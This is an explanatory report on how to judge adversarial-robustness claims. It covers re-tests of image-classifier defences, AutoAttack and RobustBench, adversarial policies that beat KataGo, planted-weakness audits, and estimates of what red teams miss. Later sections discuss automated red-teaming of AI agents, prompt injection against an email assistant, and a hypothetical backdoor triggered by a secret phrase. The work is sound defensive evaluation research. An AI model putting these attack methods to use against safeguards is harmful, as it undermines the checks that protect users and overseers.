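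By 2020 nearly all designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues still defeated all thirteen defences they selected from three leading conferences, without needing new techniques (*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, 2020). They published every case they selected, but they chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate of the whole field. The designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how to adapt it to their own.

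A defence called k-winners-take-all masks gradients on purpose. In each layer, it keeps only the largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which outputs survive, so the model's scores change abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the scores nearby. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly different copies of each image before each step of their attack. After 100 steps, the model's accuracy was 0.16%, compared with the 50.0% claimed for it under attack.

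Another of the thirteen defences tries to detect attacked images by adding random noise and checking how much the model's scores change. PGD tends to produce images on which the model is abnormally confident, and attacks that look for the smallest possible change produce images on which a little noise alters the answer. The detector can recognise both kinds. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked image until its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector's claimed detection rate was 71.4%, but it caught only 17% or 10% of these attacks, depending on its settings. When the attackers also allowed for the noise, it caught none. The original testers had used capable search algorithms but had not set them to evade the detector.

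### AutoAttack

Designing an attack for each defence takes skill, and a customer comparing twenty models cannot hire a different expert for each. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, observed that even researchers who tried to follow published guidance on testing could get it wrong. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks with no settings for the tester to choose:

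1. APGD with cross-entropy is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and resumes from the best image found so far. It measures error by cross-entropy, the usual measure in training.
2. APGD with the difference of logits ratio uses the same search but a different measure of error. It tries to push the image towards each of nine wrong classes in turn.
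3. FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the model's output scores, so masking the gradient does not affect it.

The second attack is there because cross-entropy can fail when a model is very confident. Suppose the scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but it makes the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. The difference of logits ratio, in its basic form, is

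−(score of the correct class − best score of any other class) / (highest score − third-highest score)

This gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 for the original scores, and the same value for scores of 500, 300 and 100. On one network in the study, the first attack left accuracy at 79.67% and the second reduced it to 41.16%.

AutoAttack counts an image as a failure if any of its four attacks succeeds. Croce and Hein ran it with the same settings on 49 models without random components and found lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. All nine results for defences with random components were also lower than reported.

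The table compares claims with re-tests. Every row allows the attacker to change each pixel value by about 8 steps out of 255.

| Defence | Dataset | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
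| k-winners-take-all, tailored attack | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| k-winners-take-all, AutoAttack | CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 18.5% | Croce and Hein |
| Adversarial training alone | CIFAR-10 | 47.0% | 44.0% | Croce and Hein |

AutoAttack became the standard test because it takes little computation, treats every model alike and is hard for a tester to weaken by accident. Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum, and two results for k-winners-take-all illustrate why, though they may come from different versions of the network. FAB found no adversarial examples and Square Attack caused most of the drop in accuracy, so running four different attacks exposed a weakness that one alone might have missed. But AutoAttack still left the model with 18.5% accuracy, while a tailored attack reduced it to almost zero. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot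 be automated, since no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen of the defences they tested.

### RobustBench's best figures

RobustBench is a public ranking of image classifiers that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. For each model, it also records the best known estimate of robust accuracy, which is lower than the AutoAttack result if someone has found a stronger attack. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the ranking, invites outside researchers to submit such attacks, partly to stop designers from building defences that resist AutoAttack and little else.

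In April 2026 the leading CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly, and 73.71% when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. Its designers trained it with 300 million synthetic images. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading model scored 75.22% on unaltered images and 42.66% under attack. The two models date from 2024 and 2023 respectively, and the leaderboard seems to have changed little since. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much accuracy on unaltered images robust models lose, took 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard's 8/255 category, all published between 2018 and 2024.

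A customer who chose by AutoAttack score alone would have picked a less robust model over the leader on both the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 leaderboards. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model adds an operation called MeanSparse to the network after training. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, ahead of the leader, but an attack that used the substitution trick from 2018 reduced this to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a model with the same addition fell from 44.78% to 42.25%. These drops are much smaller than those of 2018.

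The figure of 73.71% is still only an upper bound, and the next attack could push the leader below 70%. Knowing how a defence works can help an evaluator estimate how far a new model's figure will fall. In the earlier re-tests, defences that masked their gradients lost tens of percentage points to stronger attacks, while the original adversarially trained model lost three. Models trained adversarially against a strong attack also have a record of years of failed attempts to break others of their kind, which a new preprocessing step lacks.

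The re-testers kept to the designers' limits to check whether the original claims were true. Their results are therefore evidence about attackers with better methods, but not about attackers who make a different sort of change.

### Testing at more than one size

RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 ranking also depends on the choice of 8/255 as the permitted change. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Frontiers* for replacing this single test with a curve of a model's robust accuracy at every size of change. They obtain the curve with minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. The robust accuracy at size ε is the share of images for which the smallest change found is larger than ε.

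Suppose two models each classify five test images. The smallest changes that fool model A are 9, 9, 9, 9 and 10 steps out of 255. For model B they are 4, 7, 14, 15 and 16. If changes are limited to 8 steps, A classifies all five images correctly and B classifies three, so A looks much better. If the limit is 12 steps, A classifies none correctly and B still classifies three.

Scionis and colleagues found that real rankings change in this way. When they varied the size of ℓ2 changes to CIFAR-10 images, 17 of the 20 defences moved by at least five places. On ImageNet, all ten models moved by at least two places under ℓ∞ changes. However, they found only one pair of models that swapped places at an ℓ∞ size above the benchmark's, so a buyer worried about larger changes would often have chosen the same model.

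No single minimum-norm attack works best on every image, so one procedure combines several. It starts with no computing time allocated and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack most improves the result per extra query to the model. The allocation was chosen on 17 models and tested on 13 others. With 12,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on all 13 models for ℓ1 changes, 12 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞.

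The advantage under ℓ∞ is small. Scionis and colleagues score an attack by how close it comes to the best results from any attack in their pool, and a score of 100% means it matches them. AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.7% on the 13 models, and the new combination scored between 99.1% and 99.9%. The comparison is approximate, because AutoAttack tests one size of change at a time and the researchers had to draw its curve through ten points. Even if an attack scored 100%, a new attack from outside the pool might find smaller changes.

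The stronger reason to use these combinations is that evaluators rarely know how large a change an attacker will make. With a curve, they can set an acceptance criterion for a range of sizes and see whether the model fails gradually or all at once. Scionis and colleagues also test changes to a small number of pixels, measured by the ℓ0 norm, which AutoAttack doesn't cover. But even four norms describe only limited changes to pixel values, and an attacker may instead warp the image or cover part of it.

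### Withholding attacks from the defender

OpenAI's 2019 work on unforeseen adversaries introduced a test for such cases. The experimenters train a model without certain types of attack, then measure its accuracy against them. Raw accuracy is hard to interpret because some attacks are much stronger than others. They therefore compare the model with models that had trained on the very attack in the test. For an attack A, Unforeseen Attack Robustness is

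UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies under A at six sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on A, at the same six sizes)

Suppose that models trained on a fog attack reach accuracies of 85%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 45% and 30% as the fog gets thicker, a total of 370. A model that was not trained on the attack reaches 80%, 60%, 35%, 15%, 5% and 0%, a total of 195. Its UAR is 100 × 195/370, or about 53. A score near 100 would mean that the model did about as well as if its designers had known about the fog in advance.

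The choice of attack sizes matters because almost any model withstands a very weak attack. One model in the study, trained on ℓ2 changes, seemed to resist an image-warping attack, but only when the warping was slight. The experimenters chose the smallest size so that a model trained on the attack would lose almost no accuracy. They set the largest where such a model's accuracy fell below 25% or the images began to confuse people. They picked six sizes between these limits so that different attacks would be about equally difficult for models trained on them.

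The researchers trained 48 models on photographs in 100 classes and averaged each model's scores over six attacks: ℓ1 changes, warping, changes to the image's compressed JPEG form, fog, snow, and a patterned noise called Gabor noise. A normally trained model scored 14.0. The best model trained on ℓ2 changes scored 50.7, so training on one attack gave considerable protection against others, though little against fog. That model's accuracy on unaltered images was 76.8%, compared with 86.7% for the normally trained model. Training on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes together took twice as much computing and raised the best average only to 50.9.

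When the experimenters raised the size of the ℓ∞ changes used in training from 4 to 32 steps, the model's score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but its average on the six withheld attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8. Someone who tested only ℓ∞ attacks would therefore have chosen the model that did worse on the withheld attacks.

Models gained some protection without adversarial training. AugMix, which trains a model on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations, raised the average from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing ordinary accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its average from 13.4 to 19.0.

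More recent work has not closed the gap between robustness to known attacks and robustness to unforeseen ones. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) found few studies of unforeseen attacks, most of them limited to changes that people cannot see. Penalising a model for reacting too sharply to small changes in its input improved robustness to unforeseen attacks but reduced accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers also have little theory to predict which new attacks a defence will resist, given the attacks it already resists. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under several norms and reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points, which suggests that testing under one norm can greatly overstate a model's robustness. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that adversarial training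 still protects against the kind of attacks used in training, but that this protection does not transfer to other threat models.

Held-out tests come closer than re-tests to the situation of someone approving a model before its attackers appear. A large drop in performance on the withheld attacks is a good reason to reject a claim of general robustness. A high score is weaker evidence for such a claim, because the experimenters still had to think of the withheld attacks. Real attacks are not a random sample from a researcher's list of distortions, so good results on six distortions can't be used to estimate the error rate on a new attack.

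For an acceptance decision, the lowest score matters more than the average, because an attacker can choose the attack. A model that scores 90 on five withheld attacks and 10 on the sixth still averages about 77. The test also stops measuring robustness to unseen attacks once designers train on the withheld ones, which OpenAI's paper asks them not to do. A buyer who wants a held-out test therefore needs attacks that the supplier hasn't seen.

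### KataGo

The board game Go is a good test of whether a sufficiently capable system is robust without special effort, because the best programs play far better than any human and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to beat them. The threat model also covers every type of attack, since an attacker can only place a stone or pass.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained an adversary, another Go-playing network, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's response to any position but could not read its internal parameters. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although it lost to human amateurs. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used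 to train KataGo.

The first version of the attack got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It worked when KataGo did not look ahead before moving. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when this could affect the result, and trained a new adversary against the patched program. The new adversary learned the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo does not detect the danger until it is too late. Human experts learned to carry out the cyclic attack without a computer's help.

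KataGo's strength depends on how much it searches before each move. This is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. More search reduced the adversary's success, but KataGo still lost 72% of its games against the adversary with 10 million visits per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already begun using, was to start a small share of training games from positions that occur in the cyclic attack. For the second, the researchers alternated for nine rounds between training the defender against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved defender. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the vulnerability. They then trained new adversaries against each defended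 program.

| Defended program | New adversary | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | cyclic, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
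| Defender after nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Defender after nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, which nobody had seen before, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Most of the other new adversaries used variations on the cyclic attack that a human would find no harder to counter than the original. The defenders had learned to handle particular examples of the cyclic attack but not the general idea behind it.

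KataGo's extra training did protect it well against the original adversary, and the defender from the nine rounds rarely lost to any of the earlier adversaries. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any *fixed* attack takes little computing compared with finding it. In their nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defenders. They suggest that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust, but that researchers need ways to produce varied attacks with less computing.

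The Go results are a strong argument against approving a patched system after repeating only the attack that prompted the patch. KataGo would have passed that test, although a new adversary could still beat it. A better criterion would require testers to train a new adversary against the patched version and to state how much compute it may use, for instance as a share of the compute used to train the defender. That share was less than 5% for the separately trained adversary in the table and 26% for the last adversary in the nine-round series.

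Testing against a new adversary can still overstate a defender's robustness. The separately trained adversary had stopped improving and won only 4% of games against the nine-round defender at 4,096 visits. A second new adversary also failed when the defender searched deeply. A tester who had tried only these two might reasonably have approved the program for use with deep search. But the last adversary in the series, which had also trained against the earlier defenders, won 42% of games against the same program when it searched 16 times as deeply.

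## Measuring the quality of the attack generator

The failed attacks on the nine-round Go defender looked like evidence of robustness until another adversary succeeded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, warns that red teams can mislead in the same way, because testers often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources.

A tester can find out how good a generator is by running it on a model with a known weakness, or by comparing its results with those of other generators. Software engineers have long done both, though not all of their methods carry over to learned models.

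### Planted adversarial examples

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that runs an attack on a copy of the defended model, altered so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example. If the attack misses these examples, its failure against the original model is very little evidence that the model is robust.

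An image classifier usually computes a list of numbers, called features, from the image, and its last layer turns the features into class scores. The test replaces only the last layer, so that the rest of the defence stays as hard to attack as before. For each test image, the tester takes these steps:

1. Make randomly altered copies of the image, some well inside the permitted distance ε and at least one exactly at ε.
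2. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner copies in one class and the copies at distance ε in another.
3. Check that the new layer classifies all of them correctly. If it does, every copy at distance ε is an adversarial example, because it is a permitted change that alters the model's answer.
4. Run the original attack on the new two-class model and record whether it finds an adversarial example.
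5. Draw about as many random images from the permitted set as the attack examined, and record whether any of them is an adversarial example.

The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and the pass mark is 95%.

Random guessing can show whether the test is too easy. Suppose adversarial examples make up 1% of the permitted images. A hundred random guesses will find at least one about 63% of the time, so an attack that succeeds 65% of the time is barely better than guessing. The tester can make the test harder by moving the new layer's decision boundary closer to the planted examples, which shrinks the region the attack has to find. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack succeeds nearly 100% of the time. If random guessing does almost as well at that setting, or if the attack never gets near 100%, the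 tester should distrust the attack.

Three attacks on the same defence left the model with 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71% accuracy. When the attacks were tested on finding planted examples, the two weaker ones scored lower as the test became harder, while the strongest still found every example.

They then applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences. Stronger attacks had broken each of these defences or were about to. The test flagged 11 of the 13 evaluations as too weak, including those of thermometer encoding, k-winners-take-all and the detector that adds random noise.

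Two of the 13 defences were still unbroken when the study began. One was a training method from 2021 with a claimed robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its designers' attack found the planted examples for only 4% of images. The low score led Zimmermann and colleagues to a bug in the evaluation code that let some of the model's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed the bug and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1%.

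The other was a detector that rejects suspicious images. For such defences, the planted examples must also get past the detector. But the detector may rarely reject anything in the altered task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass the test. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack has to find examples that the detector rejects. The designers' attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one, because it ignored the detector. An attack that accounted for the detector scored 99% and reduced the claimed robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

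The test also passed two poor evaluations. In one, the attack tried to move the model away from its own prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected images the model had already got wrong. The test missed this mistake because the altered model starts with the right answer on every image. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

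Four attacks broke the defences they targeted but scored below 95% on the test. An attack that succeeds against the real model refutes the robustness claim, whatever its test score. A low score matters when the attack fails, or when somebody wants to use its result to estimate how robust the model is.

Since all 13 evaluations were poor, the study can't show how often the test would reject a good one. Passing the test is also necessary but not sufficient for a good evaluation, because the planted examples depend on a new last layer, and an attack that works well with that layer may still perform poorly with the original.

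### Training-time canaries

In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) plant their test cases before training. They adapted the idea from privacy research, where auditors insert unusual records, called canaries, into training data to measure how much a model reveals about them.

Here, a canary is a training image with a deliberately wrong label. The auditor trains the model as usual, then checks whether it has learned the wrong label. If it has, the auditor attacks the image to see whether a permitted change can make the model predict the true label.

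To choose the canaries, the auditor first trains a reference model on the unaltered data. For each image x, let m(x) be the true class's lead over the runner-up, and let G(x) be the sum of the sizes of the lead's gradients over all pixel values. An attacker who changes each value by up to ε can reduce the lead to roughly

m(x) − εG(x)

If the lead is 2.0, G is 100 and ε is 8/255, the result is about −1.1, so a permitted change would probably alter the answer. The auditor selects the images with the lowest results and gives each one the runner-up's label.

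Jung and Szyller replaced 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images with canaries and trained models with three versions of adversarial training. They attacked the canaries with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. Ordinary attack success is the share of correctly classified test images that the model misclassified after the attack.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Ordinary attack success | Canaries learned | Learned canaries returned to true label |
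|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

The three models have similar robust accuracy but differ considerably on the canaries. With standard adversarial training, changes of only 4/255 were enough to recover 61% of the learned canaries.

They also audited two certified defences. Under randomised smoothing, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.449 for ordinary images and 0.061 for canaries. The attack never changed a canary's label within its certified radius, as one would expect if the certificates are valid.

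A model can have a high recovery rate on canaries and still be less fragile on the images it will process in use. A canary's wrong label conflicts with what the model has learned from thousands of similar images, so the true label is often easy to restore. Even when Jung and Szyller chose both the canaries and the wrong labels at random, the attack recovered 80% of the canaries that the model had learned under standard adversarial training, which were only 3% of the total.

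The audit also provides less information about the attack than Zimmermann and colleagues' test does. A permitted change may not be able to restore a canary's true label, so a failed recovery could mean that the attack is weak or that the model is stable there. Jung and Szyller deliberately keep the attack fixed and look for the points where the defence is weakest. The method requires retraining, so an outside evaluator who receives a finished model can't use it. On ImageNet, the models learned only 2% to 15% of the canaries, which leaves far fewer cases to test.

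### AttackBench

When nobody knows where a model's weaknesses are, an evaluator can compare an attack with the best results from other attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. It limited every attack to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both ordinary runs and gradient calculations.

For each image, they recorded the smallest change with which any of the attacks fooled the model. Together these smallest changes define an imaginary best attack. They then drew the curve of the model's robust accuracy against the size of the change, once for the best attack and once for the attack they were scoring. An attack's optimality is

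(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

where A is the area under the scored attack's curve, A* is the area under the best attack's curve, and A₀ is the area if no attack ever succeeded. All three areas stop at the size where the best attack has fooled the model on every image.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the smallest changes that any attack found are 2, 4, 6 and 8 steps. The area under the best attack's curve is the average of these, which is 5, and A₀ is 8. Another attack needs changes of 2, 6, 6 and 12 steps. The curve stops at 8 steps, so the 12 counts as 8 and the area is 5.5. The attack's optimality is (8 − 5.5)/(8 − 5), or about 83%. With changes limited to 4 steps, this attack would put the model's robust accuracy at 75%, although the best results show that it is at most 50%.

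No attack averaged 100% optimality over the models. For ℓ∞ changes to CIFAR-10 images, the best attack was a version of APGD, the search algorithm used in AutoAttack, with 97.6%.

The same attack could perform very differently depending on whose code the tester used. For ℓ1 changes to CIFAR-10 images, APGD scored 90.9% in its designers' version but about 26% in a library called Art. The library restarted the search from five random points instead of one and used up the budget before trying smaller changes. But the designers' version did worse on ImageNet, where it scored 36.2% for ℓ2 changes, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 95.9%. The designers' code used cross-entropy to measure error, and AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio.

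Some of the programming errors made an attack crash, which a tester would notice. An attack that runs to the end but performs badly is more dangerous, because the tester may attribute the result to the defence. A simple check is to remove the limit on how much the attack can change an image. The attack should then succeed on every image, since it could replace each one with a picture of something else. One attack in the Foolbox library succeeded on only 38% to 43% of CIFAR-10 images even without a limit. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise testers to examine an implementation before relying on it.

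A high optimality score only shows that an attack does well compared with other attacks. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so a defence that misled all of them would make them all look optimal. The score also comes from models in the benchmark, and an attack that does well on those may do badly on a new defence. Planting adversarial examples in the new defence avoids both problems, so it makes sense to choose attacks with AttackBench and then check them with planted examples.

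### Fault seeding and mutation testing

Software engineers use planted weaknesses to estimate how many faults a test has missed. In fault seeding, an engineer adds faults to a program without telling the testers where they are. Suppose the engineer plants 20 faults, and the testers find 12 of them along with nine native faults, which were there already. The testers found 12/20, or 60%, of the planted faults. If they also found 60% of the native ones, the program had

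9 / 0.6 = 15

native faults, of which six remain.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. With 12 out of 20 found, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate runs from 36% to 81%. Those rates would put the number of remaining native faults between two and 16. Allowing for chance in finding the nine native faults would widen that range further.

A more serious problem is that planted faults may be easier to find than native ones. The person who plants them tends to make simple mistakes that affect many inputs. Native faults have already survived the developers' checks, so most of the easy ones are gone. If the testers find 60% of planted faults but only 30% of native ones, the nine native faults they found are 30% of a total of 30, and 21 remain instead of the six estimated from the planted faults.

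A chatbot developer who wanted to seed faults would face the same difficulty. Almost any tester would find that the filter had been switched off for one topic, but almost nobody would find that the model had been trained to give harmful help whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. Neither fault resembles the weaknesses that jailbreakers usually exploit, so finding the first kind would be weak evidence that a tester could find those.

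In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small fault. For example, it might replace "age is at least 18" with "age is more than 18". The engineer runs the existing tests on each mutant, and a test "kills" the mutant if the result differs from the original program's. Only a test with an age of exactly 18 would kill the mutant in this example, so if it survives, the engineer knows that this test is missing.

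Some changes have no effect on what the program does. No test can kill those mutants, so the mutation score excludes them. If a tool makes 100 mutants, of which five have no effect, and the tests kill 80, the score is 80/95, or 84%.

Zimmermann and colleagues' test resembles mutation testing, with one altered model for each image and the attack in place of the test suite. Step 3 confirms that the planted weakness exists before anyone runs the attack, which deals with the problem of changes that have no effect. An evaluator could do something similar with a chatbot by weakening one part of its safeguards at a time. The evaluator would need to show that at least one known attack exploits the weakness before blaming the generator for missing it.

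### Code coverage and neuron coverage

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines, or of the branches between them, that the tests run. It helps find code that nobody has tested, but running a line does not prove that the line is correct.

Code coverage is almost worthless for neural networks, because practically any input runs the same lines of code and the behaviour depends on the learned parameters. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. On three networks that recognise handwritten digits, the full set of 10,000 test images reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% neuron coverage, so the measure at least distinguishes between networks and test sets.

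Several studies then examined whether tests with higher coverage find more faults. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) found no moderate or strong positive correlation between five coverage measures and the share of adversarial inputs in a test set. In a further experiment with a more elaborate measure, the correlation across 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each was −0.54 on a scale from −1 to 1, meaning that test sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower coverage.

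In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that tests generated to increase neuron coverage detected fewer defects, looked less natural and produced a more biased set of predictions.

Counting failed inputs can exaggerate the number of faults, because one fault may cause many failures. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) grouped similar misclassified images and treated each group as a fault. To check that each group reflected a single fault, the researchers retrained networks on part of one group at a time. For one network, this corrected an average of 67% of the group's remaining images but only 28% of the images in other groups. Coverage rarely correlated significantly with the number of faults a test set revealed. A measure of how varied the images were did better,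 but its correlations were only about 0.25 to 0.39 on four of the networks.

Coverage is also a poor measure of a model's robustness. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compared many models on the same test images and found that those with higher neuron coverage tended to score slightly worse on one robustness measure, with correlations between −0.16 and −0.29.

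*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the early successes. Adversarial examples occur throughout the space that coverage measures divide up, so a tool that searches for them will find some wherever it looks. The successes were therefore probably due to the search rather than to coverage. In line with this, *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) found that coverage-guided tools were less effective than attacks that simply follow the gradient.

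*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) is more favourable to coverage. It reports that tests covering more of a network's "critical pathways" failed more often. Those pathways came from a method for locating faults, so the result supports testing where there is already reason to suspect a fault, but not using coverage as a general measure of how thorough a test is.

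Some newer measures also lack basic properties of a coverage criterion. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a leading example, NLC. Coverage should never fall when a tester adds tests, but NLC can, because it depends on the variance of the neurons' outputs. If a neuron outputs +10 on one test and −10 on another, the variance is 100. Adding tests that produce +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, even though the larger set includes both original tests. NLC's designers proposed ignoring tests that reduce the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. NLC also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

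An evaluator should therefore give no credit for high neuron coverage. Low coverage in the ordinary sense can still reveal that an attack tested nothing, for example because its instructions sat in a document that the AI agent never opened. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in *GreyZone* for automated red-teaming services, which generate attacks on agents and deliver them through an application's normal interfaces. They note that a failed delivery or a timeout does not show that the agent resisted, and they exclude invalid and incomplete runs from their results.

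### Overlap between independent teams

When two teams attack the same model separately, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how much both missed. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 30 weaknesses, team B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all weaknesses, then its 24 are 60% of the total, and the total is

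30 × 24 / 18 = 40

The teams know of 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different weaknesses, so about four remain unknown. Small changes in the overlap change this estimate a lot. If the teams had shared only 15 weaknesses, the estimated total would be 48, with nine still unknown.

The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to find a weakness if A found it. Teams that use the same tools, read the same papers or have similar training violate this assumption. They find and miss the same weaknesses, so their overlap is large and the estimated number of undiscovered weaknesses is too low.

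Suppose a model has 25 weaknesses that suit the methods both teams use and 100 that don't. Each team finds 80% of the 25 and 10% of the 100, or 30 in total. If chance alone determines which weaknesses each team finds within each group, the teams will share about 16 from the first group and one from the second. The estimate is 30 × 30 / 17, or about 53 weaknesses. The teams know of 43, so they would conclude that about ten remain, when the true number is 82.

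Zhou and colleagues ran four red-teaming services on 46 scenarios in ten agent applications, three times each. They confirmed each security violation with a separate program that checked the application's records, instead of relying on the service's own report. The services' success rates ranged from 21.0% to 25.4%.

Two of the services, PyRIT and Dreadnode, each broke 15 scenarios, and 13 of these were the same. The estimated total is 15 × 15 / 13, or about 17.3. Together the two services had broken 17, which suggests that almost none were left, but a third service, Promptfoo, broke another. The estimate from PyRIT and the fourth service, DeepTeam, is more misleading. DeepTeam broke 12 scenarios, all of which PyRIT had also broken, so the estimated total is exactly 15, with none left to find, but the other two services broke three more.

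All four services used GPT models to write their attacks, which may explain some of the overlap. Some scenarios were also probably much easier to break than others. Every service broke seven of them in every run, while four were broken only once in 12 runs. Nobody knows how many of the 28 unbroken scenarios a better attacker could break.

The estimated total can also be too high. This happens if the teams divide the work, so that one attacks through images and the other through documents, because they will then share few findings. It also happens if they describe one weakness in two different ways and nobody notices. With language models, it is often unclear whether two jailbreaks with different wording exploit the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by defining each scenario before the tests begin.

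Statistical methods can also estimate how many errors remain undiscovered from a single generator's results. *STADS* (2018) applies methods for counting undiscovered species to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs. The resulting bound on undiscovered errors again covers only those in the tool's search space.

A small estimated remainder is therefore weak grounds for approving a model, since an attacker may need only one of the weaknesses that both teams missed. A large remainder is a good reason to keep testing, especially when the teams used similar methods, because similar methods bias the estimate downward.

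### When a failed attack should count

These checks support a rule for accepting a model. A failed attack counts as evidence of robustness only if the same generator, with the same settings and budget, has already found comparable weaknesses.

A weakness is comparable if it falls within the same threat model and the generator has to get past the same defence to reach it. It should also be hard enough to find that random guessing rarely succeeds. Someone other than the testers should plant it, and the criterion should set the pass mark before the tests begin.

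Suppose a company uses an attack generator to test an email assistant against prompt injection, and every attack fails. The company then makes 20 copies of the assistant, each with a different small hole in its safeguards, and confirms that a known attack gets through each one. If the generator finds 19 of the 20 holes, its failure against the original is reasonable evidence that the original has no similar holes. If it finds only four, the company should discard the original test result and get a better generator. Either way, the company learns nothing about instructions hidden in images unless some of the holes involved images.

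An older version of the model can also serve as a test case if other people have already found its weaknesses. These weaknesses weren't planted, so they avoid the problem of planted ones being too easy to find. For a Go program, a tester could check whether a new method of training adversaries rediscovers the cyclic attack on the original KataGo. The generator must not be given the weakness in advance, which is hard to guarantee when it is a language model whose training data may describe it.

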